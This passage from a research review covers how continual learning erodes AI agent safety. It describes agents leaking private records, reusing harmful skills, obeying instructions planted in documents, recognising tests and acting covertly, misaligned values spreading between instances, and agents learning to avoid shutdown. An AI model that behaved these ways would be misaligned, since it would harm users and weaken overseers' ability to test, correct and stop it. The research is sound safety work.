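Al-Tawaha and colleagues measured the effect of memory growth directly. They ran an agent through simulated streams of about 4,000 interactions each, at a medical practice and a university registrar's office, and saved its memory every 200 interactions. They then tested the agent with each saved memory on the same 40 probes, without letting it store anything from the test. They counted a violation only if the agent behaved safely on the same probe without memory and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored item. In a typical violation, the agent answers one diabetic patient with details from another patient's record.

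Among the eight memory designs, failure rates rose most steeply, to between 30% and 50% of probes, in those that kept items for a long time and searched them broadly. The rate for a design that mostly used recent items stayed flat, often at 10% to 20%. These rates are higher than an office should expect, because Al-Tawaha and colleagues picked probes that at least one design had failed in a trial run. Failure rates also rose on a random set of probes, but they were lower.

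They also shuffled the order of the interactions. The rise remained for most designs, so the amount of stored material seems to matter more than the order in which it arrived. If so, testers would need to sample fewer orderings of the same experience. However, one design, which stores memories in a tree, depended heavily on order. Shao and colleagues' refund case also suggests that a single event can matter a great deal.

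The same study found the effect in OpenClaw, an agent that works on the user's own computer and keeps its memory in plain text files, and in a similar agent called SecLaw. Researchers gave the agents 20 routine developer tasks during which they should not reveal a planted password, and padded their memory with up to 20,000 tokens (word fragments) of unrelated developer work. Violations rose with the padding in all seven combinations of model and agent tested, and the agents never remarked that anything was wrong. GPT-5.4's violation rate reached 10% (two tasks) in OpenClaw and 30% in SecLaw.

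### Skills that carry harm forward

Many agents now store skills, which are written procedures for jobs likely to recur. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examine how a harmful procedure can survive in such a skill. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to write a script that sends a project's settings file, including passwords, to an outside address, and to save the script as the team's standard. Weeks later, someone requests the standard scripts for a new copy of the project. The agent follows its skill and sends out the passwords, although the second request was harmless.

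The researchers built 25 episodes of 21 tasks each. Nine tasks were malicious, nine were harmless tasks of a related kind, and the last three were harmless tasks in a new session. Only the skill library carried over between tasks. Four agents, including Claude Code and OpenClaw, all ran on MiniMax-M2.7. The researchers tested 21 pairings of these agents with six methods of writing skills, and compared each pairing with the same agent without learning.

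Agents with skills completed more of the malicious tasks in 17 of the 21 pairings. In the worst case, the rate for an agent called Hermes rose from 43.6% to 83.6%. In 15 pairings, the agent also did harm in the new session, where the requests were innocent. Learning also improved the agent's harmless work in 15 pairings, so a developer who tracked only usefulness would have seen an improvement.

When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmless experience alone made an agent more likely to go along with harmful requests. Mao and colleagues measured harm that nobody had requested, which mostly required a bad example to copy.

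### Learning to obey a document

*Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ordinary use erodes an agent's resistance to indirect prompt injection. In this common attack, an outsider puts an instruction in a document or message, and the agent obeys it as though the user had asked. Earlier tests measured resistance in agents that do not change.

During the learning phase, a simulated user asked OpenClaw to read a file or message and carry out the task described in it. The request was legitimate, and the user thanked the agent afterward. In the test phase, the user asked only for a summary of a new document or what it contained, but the document included a similar instruction from someone else. A program then checked whether the agent had actually carried out that instruction by creating a file, sending a message or adding a person to a channel.

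One version of OpenClaw wrote skills as it learned. After just 12 conversations, its average attack success rate across five kinds of task had risen on all four models, including from 4.7% to 53.5% on GPT-OSS-120B and from 1.3% to 19.2% on Qwen3.8-27B. Another version learned through 64 weight updates based on the user's reactions. Its attack success rate rose on all three models tested, from 7.2% to 46.5%, from 1.2% to 18.5% and from 3.0% to 6.0%.

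The controls make this the most informative of the experiments on why safety declines. On one file task, attack success against Qwen3.8-27B with skills rose from 0% to 35.8%. It stayed at 0% when the user criticised the agent for carrying out the task in the file, and when the learning documents contained no task. Adding 12 ordinary reading requests to the original 12 conversations only lowered it to 35.0%. But when the documents in the added requests contained a task and the user praised the agent for leaving it alone, attack success fell to 5.8%.

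The agent had learned from praise for doing what the document said, but the praise didn't make clear that the action was acceptable because the user had permitted it. The agent therefore learned too broad a lesson. One of its learned skills, which Wang and colleagues reproduce, treats instructions in a file as a checklist and any skipped instruction as a mistake. Ordinary users would have no reason to notice that their feedback left anything out.

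The lesson also affected other actions. The researchers gave an agent seven of these skills and tried 27 preselected harmful instructions, such as deleting files, that had not come up during learning. The agent complied in 119 of 162 conversations, compared with one of 162 for an agent with no skills.

### What changes when the weights change

Training a neural network on something new can damage what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Safety training is vulnerable to this too. In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets could weaken a model's safety. Chan cites this finding in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* as an early warning about models that learn continually. Chan also mentions a more recent example, in which Jack Morris largely undid the assistant training of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b by training it on a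 small collection of web text.

Self-training gives similar results in newer models. Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, trained three small models (one to four billion parameters) for 500 steps. One method trained the models in mathematics on problems they wrote themselves, and the other had them invent and solve tasks with no outside data. The models initially refused 96% to 99% of 520 harmful requests. Their refusal rates fell by 15 to 20 percentage points in the first 200 steps and ended at around 70% to 75%.

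Nobody had included harmful material in this training. But the models were small and worked through exercises, without users or real tasks, so the results are better evidence about the training method than about any released agent. Wang and colleagues' weight-update experiment is closer to real use because the model learns from a user's reactions, as Cursor's Composer does, although the user is simulated.

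Wang and colleagues also found that an agent's behavior can change suddenly when it learns through its weights, not only when it learns through memory. On one task, GPT-OSS-120B, learning through its weights, obeyed planted instructions in 27.5% of tests after 24 updates and 75.0% after 32. Between those two points, it switched from resisting to obeying on 19 of the 40 test documents and from obeying to resisting on none. The smooth decline that Shao and colleagues measured over 200 steps may be typical of their training method, but developers can't assume that safety will always decline smoothly.

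Emergent misalignment is a different effect. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on insecure code, and the models then behaved badly in areas unrelated to code. Shao and colleagues point out that this has limited implications for learning agents, because somebody had to assemble the insecure examples, whereas an agent that learns on the job collects its own experience. Such an agent could still come across a similar set, for instance if its users kept accepting insecure code, but this is conjecture.

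The self-training experiments measured refusals and unsafe actions. A fall in refusals doesn't necessarily mean a model has become generally hostile. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the file-deleting agent's behavior resembled emergent misalignment in that narrow learning had broad effects. But that agent learned through skills, with its weights unchanged, and it was obedience to documents that spread.

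Researchers have had mixed success in reducing the loss of safety caused by updating a model's weights. Shao and colleagues gave one self-trained model safety training afterwards, and its score on a safety test rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%. Liu and colleagues restrict the training itself. They identify the internal features that most strongly cause refusals, less than 2% of the total, and penalise changes to them while the rest of the model learns. They report that this preserves more safety than adding a safety reward, with little loss of ability.

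### Cases where agents stayed safe or became safer

Learning did no measurable harm in many cases, which the averages obscure. Wang and colleagues made 35 comparisons of a model on a task before and after learning. Attack success rose in 23, stayed the same in nine and fell in three, once from 7.5% to zero. On the file task with skills, Qwen3.8-27B learned to ask whether the user wanted the file created, and it resisted all 40 planted instructions. The program that wrote this skill library had also written the checklist skill.

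Some of the unchanged results are less reassuring than they look, because the agent had also become much worse at the task. GPT-OSS-120B never added a colleague to a channel because of an instruction planted in an email, either before or after its weights changed. But when the user asked it to add one, its success rate fell from 95.4% before learning to 5.7% after.

In Mao and colleagues' experiment, learning reduced the number of malicious tasks completed in four of the 21 pairings, three of them on OpenAI's Codex agent. The decreases ranged from one to 20 tasks out of 225. Chance could explain most of them, as well as some of the 17 increases, the smallest of which was also one task.

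A better memory system helped in some of Xie and colleagues' tests. In the first round of the tool tasks, Qwen3-32B failed 78.3% of the time without memory and 60.2% with A-MEM, which organises and links its entries. The difference was about as large in the third round, and it was similar for a second model. The memory store contained correct procedures as well as misleading ones, which may be why it helped. On the questions, however, both models did much worse with A-MEM than without memory.

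Developers can also try to make agents' experience safer. Zhao and colleagues added 50 harmful tasks to their agents' experience. When the agents' memories of these tasks included refusals, attack success rose much less than it otherwise did, even if some of the other memories recorded harmful tasks the agent had completed. However, the agents also succeeded less often at harmless tasks because they refused too readily.

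Mao and colleagues found the same trade-off with their method, SafeEvolve. A second model checks each new skill and removes unsafe steps, and the agent drops skills that later lead to harm. On OpenClaw, this reduced harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but it also reduced completion of harmless tasks there from 53.3% to 40.7%. A gentler version kept nearly all of the agent's usefulness, with harm at 5.3%. Neither version made the agent as safe as it was without learning. During the learning phase, the agent still completed 66% of the malicious tasks, compared with 44% for an agent that wrote no skills.

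Another system with the same name has a more ambitious aim. *SafeEvolve* (2026) describes an agent that uses its experience to improve its own safety by changing both the model and the software around it. In one example, the agent retrieves guidance about private records, refuses to search for them and offers to help with a privacy audit instead. The paper acknowledges that demonstrating real self-improvement would require tests over many generations of the agent, which standard benchmarks do not provide.

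### Short histories and chosen experience

An office assistant that handles 20 tasks a day would complete one of Mao and colleagues' episodes in about a day. It would also exceed the 12 conversations used to create Wang and colleagues' skills within its first day. At that pace, the 4,000 interactions in Al-Tawaha and colleagues' simulated offices would take about 200 days, but the streams were synthetic and the weights never changed. For agents whose weights are updated from users' reactions, the longest of these histories is 64 updates, which would take about two weeks at Cursor's fastest pace of one update every five hours.

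It is unclear in which direction longer histories would change the results. Many of the curves rise early and then level off, which suggests that short tests may catch much of the effect, but the refund case and the longer runs by Zhao and colleagues suggest that short tests may miss some of it. An agent in long use might also receive more corrections, and Wang and colleagues' controls show that the right correction can undo most of the damage. The simulated user in their main experiment never gave that correction, but a real user who found an unwanted file might well complain.

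The experience that researchers choose to give an agent matters even more for interpreting the numbers. Half of the learning tasks in Mao and colleagues' episodes were malicious, Xie and colleagues planted misleading memories before the first round, and the user in Wang and colleagues' study asked the agent to follow a document's instructions in every learning conversation. These are sensible ways to find out whether an effect exists and what causes it. To estimate how often released agents become unsafe, researchers would need to give an agent the mix of experience that real users supply and compare it with a matched copy that does not learn.

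Most of the experiments also changed one part of an agent at a time. Wang and colleagues leave the combination of new skills and new weights to future work. A released agent may learn in both ways at once, so a later version of the model may follow skills more literally than the earlier version, which applied them sensibly.

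## How experience in a sandbox differs from experience at work

An unrealistic sandbox misleads testers about how any agent will behave, and an agent that keeps learning also learns the wrong things from it. If simulated customers never react when the agent wrongly grants a refund, the tester doesn't see how the agent handles a reaction, and the agent doesn't learn from one. The released copy will meet customers who do react, and learning from them may make it behave differently from the agent that was tested.

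### Months of memory, real users and real consequences

Even tests of an agent's memory often leave out the links between tasks. *MemoryArena* (2026) notes that an earlier benchmark ran independent tasks one after another. In its own tests, an agent's actions in one session affect what it can do in later ones. Tasks at work are rarely independent. If an agent files a contract under the wrong client in March, it may give wrong advice in June as a result.

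*No Reset* (2026) tested agents on two existing sets of tasks, with the same scoring, but removed the reset between tasks so that they shared a history. Accuracy fell by an amount that varied by model, and every model changed how it divided its effort. The agents saved work by reusing scripts and earlier knowledge, but they also carried unchecked assumptions into later tasks. The results show that resets can hide errors that an agent would make at work, but they cover accuracy, not safety, and the agents learned from accumulated context, not from weight updates during the test.

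A tester could fill an agent's memory with months of invented notes, but this may not be enough, as Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, explains in *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*. An agent's earlier notes often affect how it approaches a task, and therefore what it records afterwards. Over time, the agent also keeps some notes and drops others. Invented notes can match real ones in length and subject without having gone through that selection. The history behind the notes may matter less for simple failures. When Al-Tawaha and colleagues shuffled the order of an agent's experiences, most memory designs still leaked more private details as they filled up.

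OpenAI has tried to make tests more realistic by reusing real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. They measured how often the replies fell into 20 categories of misbehaviour and compared these rates with the rates after release. Among categories whose real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. Where they could compare it with a test made of prompts that had caused trouble before, the method was right 92% of the time and the other test was right 54% of the time.

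The size of the change was harder to predict. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to technical differences between the simulation and the real service, and think better engineering could remove many of them.

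Learning agents pose a further problem for this method. The agent writes a single reply to a history that an older model helped to create. No user reacts to the reply, so the agent cannot learn from a reaction. The method can therefore show how an agent would behave in realistic situations on the day of release, but not what it would learn from them.

Real consequences are even harder to reproduce, because an unreleased agent that acts on live systems could cause the harm the tester wants to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model simulate the results of the agent's actions. They gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past results and read-only access to network services. They then showed a third model one real and one simulated session and asked it which was real. It chose the simulated session 11.6%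 of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all of them. Random guessing would give 50%.

That is impressive, but the comparison covered only the final turn of each session, and many consequences take longer to appear. An agent can learn something from a customer who leaves after three months of bad service that it won't learn from any simulated tool result.

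A sandbox may also leave out other copies of the agent. If released copies share notes or work on the same code, one can learn from another's experience, and a test of an isolated copy will not show this.

### How an agent's goals might change at work

The experiments described so far measured changes in what agents do, such as refusing fewer harmful requests. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, from the 2026 sequence *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, argues that experience at work could also change an agent's goals. It describes three ways this could happen, and the case for all three is based mostly on reasoning.

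One difference is that nobody selects the experience at work for safety. Before release, a company can remove training exercises that reward bad behaviour and add ones that reinforce good behaviour. After release, the agent learns from whatever job it has, so doing well at that job becomes its new training objective. The sequence compares this with how jobs change people. People who bill by the hour may become less honest about their time, and salespeople may get better at manipulation. The agent that learned to grant refunds for high ratings fits this pattern, although its behaviour shows a bad habit and not necessarily a new goal.

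An agent's goals might also change because it thinks about them. Richard Ngo uses "value systematization" to mean that an agent comes to treat its existing values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. His example is a person who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and becomes a utilitarian, someone who cares mainly about maximising welfare. Such reasoning can lead to conclusions many people welcome, such as concern for animals, but also to ones almost everyone would find atrocious.

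The sequence gives several reasons why a working agent might reflect on its goals:

- Its goals may conflict. An agent that should be both helpful and honest may find that it can't be fully both, and decide that one matters more.
- It may face a situation in which people's preferences are unclear.
- It may change its mind about how the world works. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that personal identity is nothing beyond psychological continuity, and inferred that it makes little sense to care greatly about one's own future welfare and not at all about other people's.
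- Its developer may encourage reflection. Anthropic's constitution for Claude expresses the hope that Claude will examine its values and come to endorse them.

An agent with stored memory can write down its conclusions and build on them in the next session. If a sandbox resets the agent after each task, testers will therefore see at most the first step in a long series of reflections.

Values can also spread between instances that share a memory, since a conclusion one instance reaches can affect all the others. Mallen argues that dangerous values would have an advantage in spreading, because an instance whose goal is long-term influence has a reason to pass its values on to later instances, while one whose only goal is to finish its current task does not. A disposition that is rare at first could therefore become common.

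A sandbox test could miss a rare harmful behavior because it covers far fewer tasks than the agent will handle at work. Suppose an instance writes a harmful note to its memory once in 100,000 tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of producing such a note, but a service that handles a million tasks a day will produce about ten a day. Each note affects one instance if instances have separate memories, but it could affect every instance that reads it if they share a memory.

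Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes the spread of misalignment during deployment as the most plausible way, in the near future, for AI systems to start consistently working against their developers. An agent that had such aims from the start would have to hide them throughout training and testing, while one that acquires them at work has nothing to hide during the test. For example, an agent might only consider extreme strategies once it has an unusually ambitious task and real resources.

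The main real-world example is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which for a time often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. Redwood Research describes this as a trait that arose by chance and spread through the internet while Grok was in use. The case is evidence that a trait can spread without a change to the model's weights. But Grok's persona was conspicuous, while the argument is mainly about long-term goals that an agent would hide.

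Of the developers' reports that Redwood Research examined, only Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos explicitly discussed misalignment spreading during use. A key reason Anthropic gave for not worrying was that Mythos was too poor at making long-term plans and carrying them out unnoticed. Redwood Research largely agreed and thought such spread was quite unlikely with the models of that time, but it expected that this reason would soon stop applying as models improved.

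### Why goals might stay the same

An agent may think hard about how to finish a project without asking whether the project is worthwhile, and developers may build agents that don't question their instructions. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* replies that even a purely practical agent will be able to question goals, because planning often involves asking whether a subgoal is worth pursuing. It concedes that this questioning may never reach the agent's highest goals.

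Researchers disagree on this point. In *Perspectives on continual learning*, a survey from the same sequence, eight of nine respondents expected learning agents to reflect on their goals, but only three of seven expected this to cause significant goal drift in the first learning agents capable of doing most jobs. These results are weak evidence because the survey was small and by its own account "fairly low-effort", and its respondents included Mallen, who had already argued that the risk was real.

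Another reason for optimism is character training, which aims to give a model stable values and manner. The sequence expresses cautious optimism that better character training will make it hard for later experience to override a model's character. If an agent learns through its weights, its developer could repeat a small amount of this training with every update. The evidence so far is not very encouraging. Extra safety training did little to help Shao and colleagues' self-trained model, though this was ordinary safety training, applied once, after the model's safety had already been damaged.

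The form of an agent's memory also matters. The sequence describes all these risks as much more severe if learning can take an agent arbitrarily far from the tested checkpoint and people cannot read what it has learned. An agent with fixed weights that learns through written notes can change only so far, and a developer can read and delete the notes. According to the sequence, companies are somewhat unlikely to release agents without such limits to the general public, although competition could push them to.

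Storing an agent's memory as readable text helps only if someone recognises a bad lesson in it. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, most of the memories that made an agent unsafe were ordinary lists of steps. The skill that led Wang and colleagues' agent to obey instructions in documents looked like advice to be thorough. Text is also easy to copy, so a bad lesson in a file can spread to another agent more easily than one stored in the model's weights.

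In the comments on *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, a reader argues that training puts much more pressure on a model than the selection of text notes does, so if training has not produced a desire for power, selecting notes probably won't either. The reader expects careless work and cheating on tasks to spread first. Mallen replies that work after release continues, unlike training exercises, and that an agent whose successors will continue its project has more reason to think about the long term. He accepts that a model's good behaviour in training reduces the risk, but not that it makes the risk negligible.

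So far, the measurements fit the reader's prediction better. Agents have leaked private records, taken unsafe shortcuts and obeyed the wrong instructions, but no experiment described here has shown an agent developing a new long-term goal through reflection. Mallen calls the spread of misaligned values speculative and says there are no clear concrete examples. To test the idea directly, researchers could give two copies the same conflicting goals and the same work for several months, and let only one store its conclusions.

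Continual learning could also make agents safer, because a developer could quickly correct an agent that behaves badly in a situation nobody foresaw. It is unknown whether agents will learn good values from experience as readily as they learn skills.

### Learning to recognise a test

A sandbox also gives an agent the experience of taking a test, which ordinary work does not. Language models are already fairly good at telling tests from real use when asked. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to classify them. The paper reports AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

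The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, well above chance. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company scored highest. Some of this may come from differences in writing style. When the researchers had six models rate real transcripts, about 11% of the variation in the ratings depended on which model had written the transcript.

Williams and colleagues found a much larger difference when they used a mix of public tests and OpenAI's private ones. GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of the runs in every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". When the researchers built tests from real conversations, the model labelled those as tests at most 2.6 times as often as it did real conversations. Testers can therefore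 avoid much of this recognition by making their tests less artificial.

Testers probably can't remove every clue that a model is being tested. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes clues in the test environment from clues in the task itself. Testers can improve the environment, but some dangerous behaviour would occur only in high-stakes situations that models rarely meet in use. A model that knows these situations are rare has good reason to suspect a test when it meets one, however realistic the details are.

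A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise think about whether it is being tested, so researchers also look for remarks about testing in its written reasoning. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 made such remarks in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in two groups of alignment tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives rates for another model that are close to those in normal use, except on a test of attempts to talk the model out of its safeguards.

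That report also notes that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using only a model's internal activity, with an AUROC above 0.7 for all six models studied. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that safety claims need to specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured. Infrequent mentions of testing in a model's written reasoning are therefore only weak evidence that it doesn't recognise tests.

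The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues, who found that how readily models complied with requests differed by more than 1% between contexts in only five of 25 models. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that remarks about testing had limited effect on behaviour. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), however, describes experiments on covert actions, in which a model acts against instructions and hides it. Reasoning about being in a test could reduce such actions, and removing that reasoning could increase them. Recognising a test may therefore have little effect on most behaviour but still distort some of the tests that matter most for safety.

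None of these studies followed an agent as it built up memories of earlier tests. A fixed agent can use only what it learned in training, but an agent with stored memory could record what tests look like and recognise the next one more easily. It might then behave more carefully in tests than at work. It might also learn that deleting things in a simulated system does no harm, and then delete things carelessly in a real one.

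Recognizing a test could also change what the agent learns. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that an agent that chooses some of its own experiences may explore differently if it knows it is being tested. Its learning history would then differ from the one it would have had at work, even if each of its answers seemed normal.

### Testing a copy and discarding it

A tester can prevent an agent from remembering a test by giving the test to a copy instead. The tester saves the agent's complete state, tests the copy, records the results and deletes the copy along with everything it learned.

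*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) used a version of this method on several personal assistants. For one of them, Hermes, the researchers loaded 18 past sessions in chronological order and let the agent update its memories and skills after each one. They then froze the stored information and started every probe from that state, so no probe could affect the next. They ran more than 9,000 probes across all the agents and settings in this part of the study.

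For this to work, the tester has to delete everything the copy learned. If the copy wrote to a memory that other instances share, or if its conversations later become training data, what it learned will remain after the copy is deleted. Deletion also doesn't make the agent forget clues it learned to recognise before the test. To prevent it from learning them, a developer would have to control what the agent knows about the world from the beginning, for example by training it in a simulated world that hides the real one.

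More basically, the agent loses useful lessons too. Suppose an agent deletes a file in the sandbox, the simulated user objects, and the agent makes a note to ask first in future. If the developer discards this copy and releases the original, the released agent won't have that note and may learn to ask only after deleting a real user's file. The right feedback can make a large difference, as it did when Wang and colleagues' simulated user praised the agent for leaving a document's instructions alone.

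The tester may also lose information by deleting the copy too soon. A probe shows how an agent responds to a situation, but not how the experience would change the agent. A tester who deleted Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent right after it gave an unreasonable refund would have seen a small mistake but missed the rule the agent learned from the high rating that followed.

The solution is to let some copies continue for a while before deleting them. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes a comparison in which one copy keeps its state between tasks while a matched copy resets. If both take the same probes, the difference in their results shows what the first copy gained or lost by learning.

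A developer who finds a useful lesson this way may want to keep it. If the agent stores what it learns in readable notes, the developer can transfer the note about asking before deleting files and leave out everything about the test. The resulting agent is slightly different and needs its own test. If the agent learns through weight updates, the developer has no reliable way to keep the lesson and remove the knowledge of the test.

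### Interruption as a lesson

People sometimes stop an agent while it is working, either to prevent harm or for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent. A learning agent may draw the wrong conclusion from being stopped. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong worked out mathematically when an agent can avoid this mistake. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in its 2016 announcement *New paper safely interruptible agents*, presents their paper as a new approach to corrigibility, which roughly means that an agent does not resist correction.

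In one example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes inside for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and brings it inside, so it gets no reward. The owner wants the robot to carry boxes. But if the robot treats the shutdowns as part of the job, carrying a box brings an average reward of only 0.5, so it learns to stay inside. A robot that did this might also learn to prevent people from shutting it down.

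Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour, not as an event in its environment. Let *π* be the agent's own policy, *π*ᴵ the behaviour that the operator imposes, and *q* the probability of an interruption in the current situation. The agent then takes action *a* with probability

(1 − *q*) × *π*(*a*) + *q* × *π*ᴵ(*a*)

The agent is safely interruptible if the effect of past interruptions on its own policy, *π*, disappears in the long run. *π* must become as good as the best policy for an agent that will never be interrupted again. The agent still has to obey interruptions but must not plan around them.

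Whether an agent meets this condition depends on its learning algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both keep a table of estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward the agent expects if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, they adjust the estimate towards a target. If the agent receives reward *r* and arrives in situation *s*′, the targets are:

- Q-learning: *r* + *γ* × (the highest *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) for any action *a*′)
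- Sarsa: *r* + *γ* × *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), where *a*′ is the action the agent actually takes next

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. Q-learning bases its estimate of a step on the best action available next, so a forced action does not lower that estimate. Sarsa bases its estimate on the action the agent takes next, even if that action is forced, so an interruption makes the earlier step look worse.

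In a small example of what can go wrong, an agent with a discount factor *γ* of 0.5 can earn 0.9 at every step, worth 1.8 in total, or 1 at every step, worth 2. The better option takes it through a situation in which an operator can force an action that pays nothing. If this happens at least half the time, that option is worth no more than 1.75. An agent that includes interruptions in its estimates of value will therefore always choose 0.9 and avoid the situation in which the operator could interrupt it.

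A small change fixes Sarsa. When someone interrupts the agent, the update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the interruption forced. Orseau and Armstrong prove that this version meets the condition.

The proofs for both algorithms assume that the agent faces a limited number of situations, can reach all of them, and never stops exploring every action. The probability of obeying an interruption must also rise gradually, so that interruptions don't prevent the agent from exploring. Even then, the guarantee applies only in the long run, and a released agent could behave badly for a long time before the bias disappears.

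Orseau and Armstrong also consider idealised agents that no computer could run. AIXI, a theoretical agent that can in principle learn any computable pattern, is not a good candidate because it doesn't always explore enough to find the best policy. A different ideal agent, which explores more, can meet a weaker version of the condition in every deterministic computable environment. Orseau and Armstrong leave the question open for policy search, where an algorithm adjusts the agent's policy directly. This gap is important because reinforcement learning for language models usually uses policy search.

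The proofs don't cover stored memory either. An agent might write a note that users tend to stop long jobs, and then cut corners to finish sooner. A developer could prevent the agent from saving anything from interrupted sessions, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories is also likely to introduce a bias. For example, if users mostly step in when the agent is about to make a mistake, the agent would lose its records of mistakes.

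They also assume that the reward is already correct and that an interruption contains no information about the task. Interruptions caused by rain at the warehouse contain none, but those from real users often do. When someone stops an agent because it is deleting the wrong folder, the agent should learn to leave that folder alone without learning to avoid being stopped. A sandbox that never interrupts the agent cannot show which of these lessons it would learn.

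## Raising learning agents in simulated worlds

A developer who expects an agent to keep changing can ask whether agents built the same way usually turn out safe, whatever happens to them. Jacob Cannell, a startup founder who writes about AI and neuroscience, proposed a way to test this in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), where LOVE stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment". Agents would grow up in a simulation sandbox, or "simbox", without knowing that our world exists, and the developer would keep the designs whose agents became altruistic adults.

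Cannell was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly a person's general ability, which would learn from its own life much as a child does. Much of the essay argues that such systems will resemble brains. The testing idea doesn't depend heavily on that argument, and one reader who reviewed the essay at length thought the simbox was a valuable guide to safe testing even if the rest was wrong.

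### From childhood to absolute power

A design is everything the developer fixes before an agent's life begins, which is the starting state *z*₀ and the update rule *U*. The developer tries many designs, running many agents of each in worlds of increasing complexity. The simplest world could be a text adventure in which a language model describes what each agent sees. A more complex one might resemble the building game Minecraft, and the largest would be fantasy worlds where magic takes the place of technology. In all of them, agents have to cooperate and compete to survive.

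To measure altruism, the developer steers agents into situations where their choices strongly affect others who want something different. Panels of human judges score what the agents do, and simpler AI systems learn to predict the judges' scores so that more cases can be scored. The agents never receive the scores, so they cannot learn to please the judges. The judges can also inspect an agent's recorded thoughts.

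The most promising designs go on to a final test in which one agent wins control of its world. In Cannell's example, the winner can give up its own life to revive all the other agents and give them lasting power, or it can keep permanent power while the others stay dead.

The other agents can judge the result too. The developer copies them out of several finished worlds, including those who died, and asks which world they would choose to live in again. Cannell compares this to the VCG mechanism, a method from auction theory that measures how much one participant's decision helps or harms everyone else. If *u*ⱼ is how good agent *j* considers an outcome to be, the winner's score is the sum over all the other agents of

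*u*ⱼ(the world after the winner's decision) − *u*ⱼ(the world without it)

Most agents never leave the simulation. The developer uses them to choose a design, then releases a new agent that is built to that design and raised in the real world. This new agent has not itself been tested. A pass in simulation is therefore a prediction about other agents of the same design, whereas a pass in an ordinary sandbox test applies to the agent that was tested.

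### Selfish children

Cannell expects altruism scores to fluctuate, especially early in an agent's life, because of how the agents would learn. A newborn agent cannot care about others before it discovers that they exist, so it starts with a selfish goal. That goal is its own "empowerment", which roughly means keeping as many future options open as possible. This gives it a reason to explore and gain skills. Other agents affect its options, so it learns to predict what they want.

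The design then has to connect those predictions to the agent's own goals. Cannell suggests copying a method that evolution may have used. A baby has a crude built-in face detector that responds to little more than a smiley face. Because it is active at the same moments as the much better face recognition the baby later learns, the brain can find the learned version and connect it to older instincts. A similar crude detector for what others want could help an agent find the accurate model it has learned and make serving those wants its goal.

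If the change comes too early, the agent may learn poorly or misunderstand the others. If it comes too late, the result may be a powerful selfish agent.

A developer who rejected every agent with a low score in childhood would therefore throw out good designs. A high score in childhood is also weak evidence, since a weak agent that depends on its neighbours has selfish reasons to be nice to them. The developer needs to measure the agent repeatedly as it develops, and again once it no longer needs anyone's help. Agents that score low early and improve later are the opposite of most of the measured cases, in which agents began with good safety training and got worse.

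Even the final test covers only one decision. A continual learning agent, as Abel and colleagues define it, never settles on one way of behaving, although the word "adult" suggests that its character has settled. It might save its world on the day it takes power and become a tyrant ten years later. The developer could keep the simulation running after the victory, at extra cost, but would still have to decide when to stop.

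### From a good design to a good agent

The argument for releasing the new agent depends on the premise that agents with the same design and a similar upbringing develop similar characters. The new agent has the same design as the agents in the simbox and will have a similar upbringing. Those agents became altruistic, so by this argument the new agent will too.

A developer can copy code exactly, so the easiest assumption to defend is that the released agent has the same design as the tested one. But the released agent may run on far more hardware and will certainly have far more knowledge. Cannell limits both in the simbox for safety and hopes that many runs will show how altruism changes with scale. Extrapolating from those runs also assumes that the trend continues beyond the tested range.

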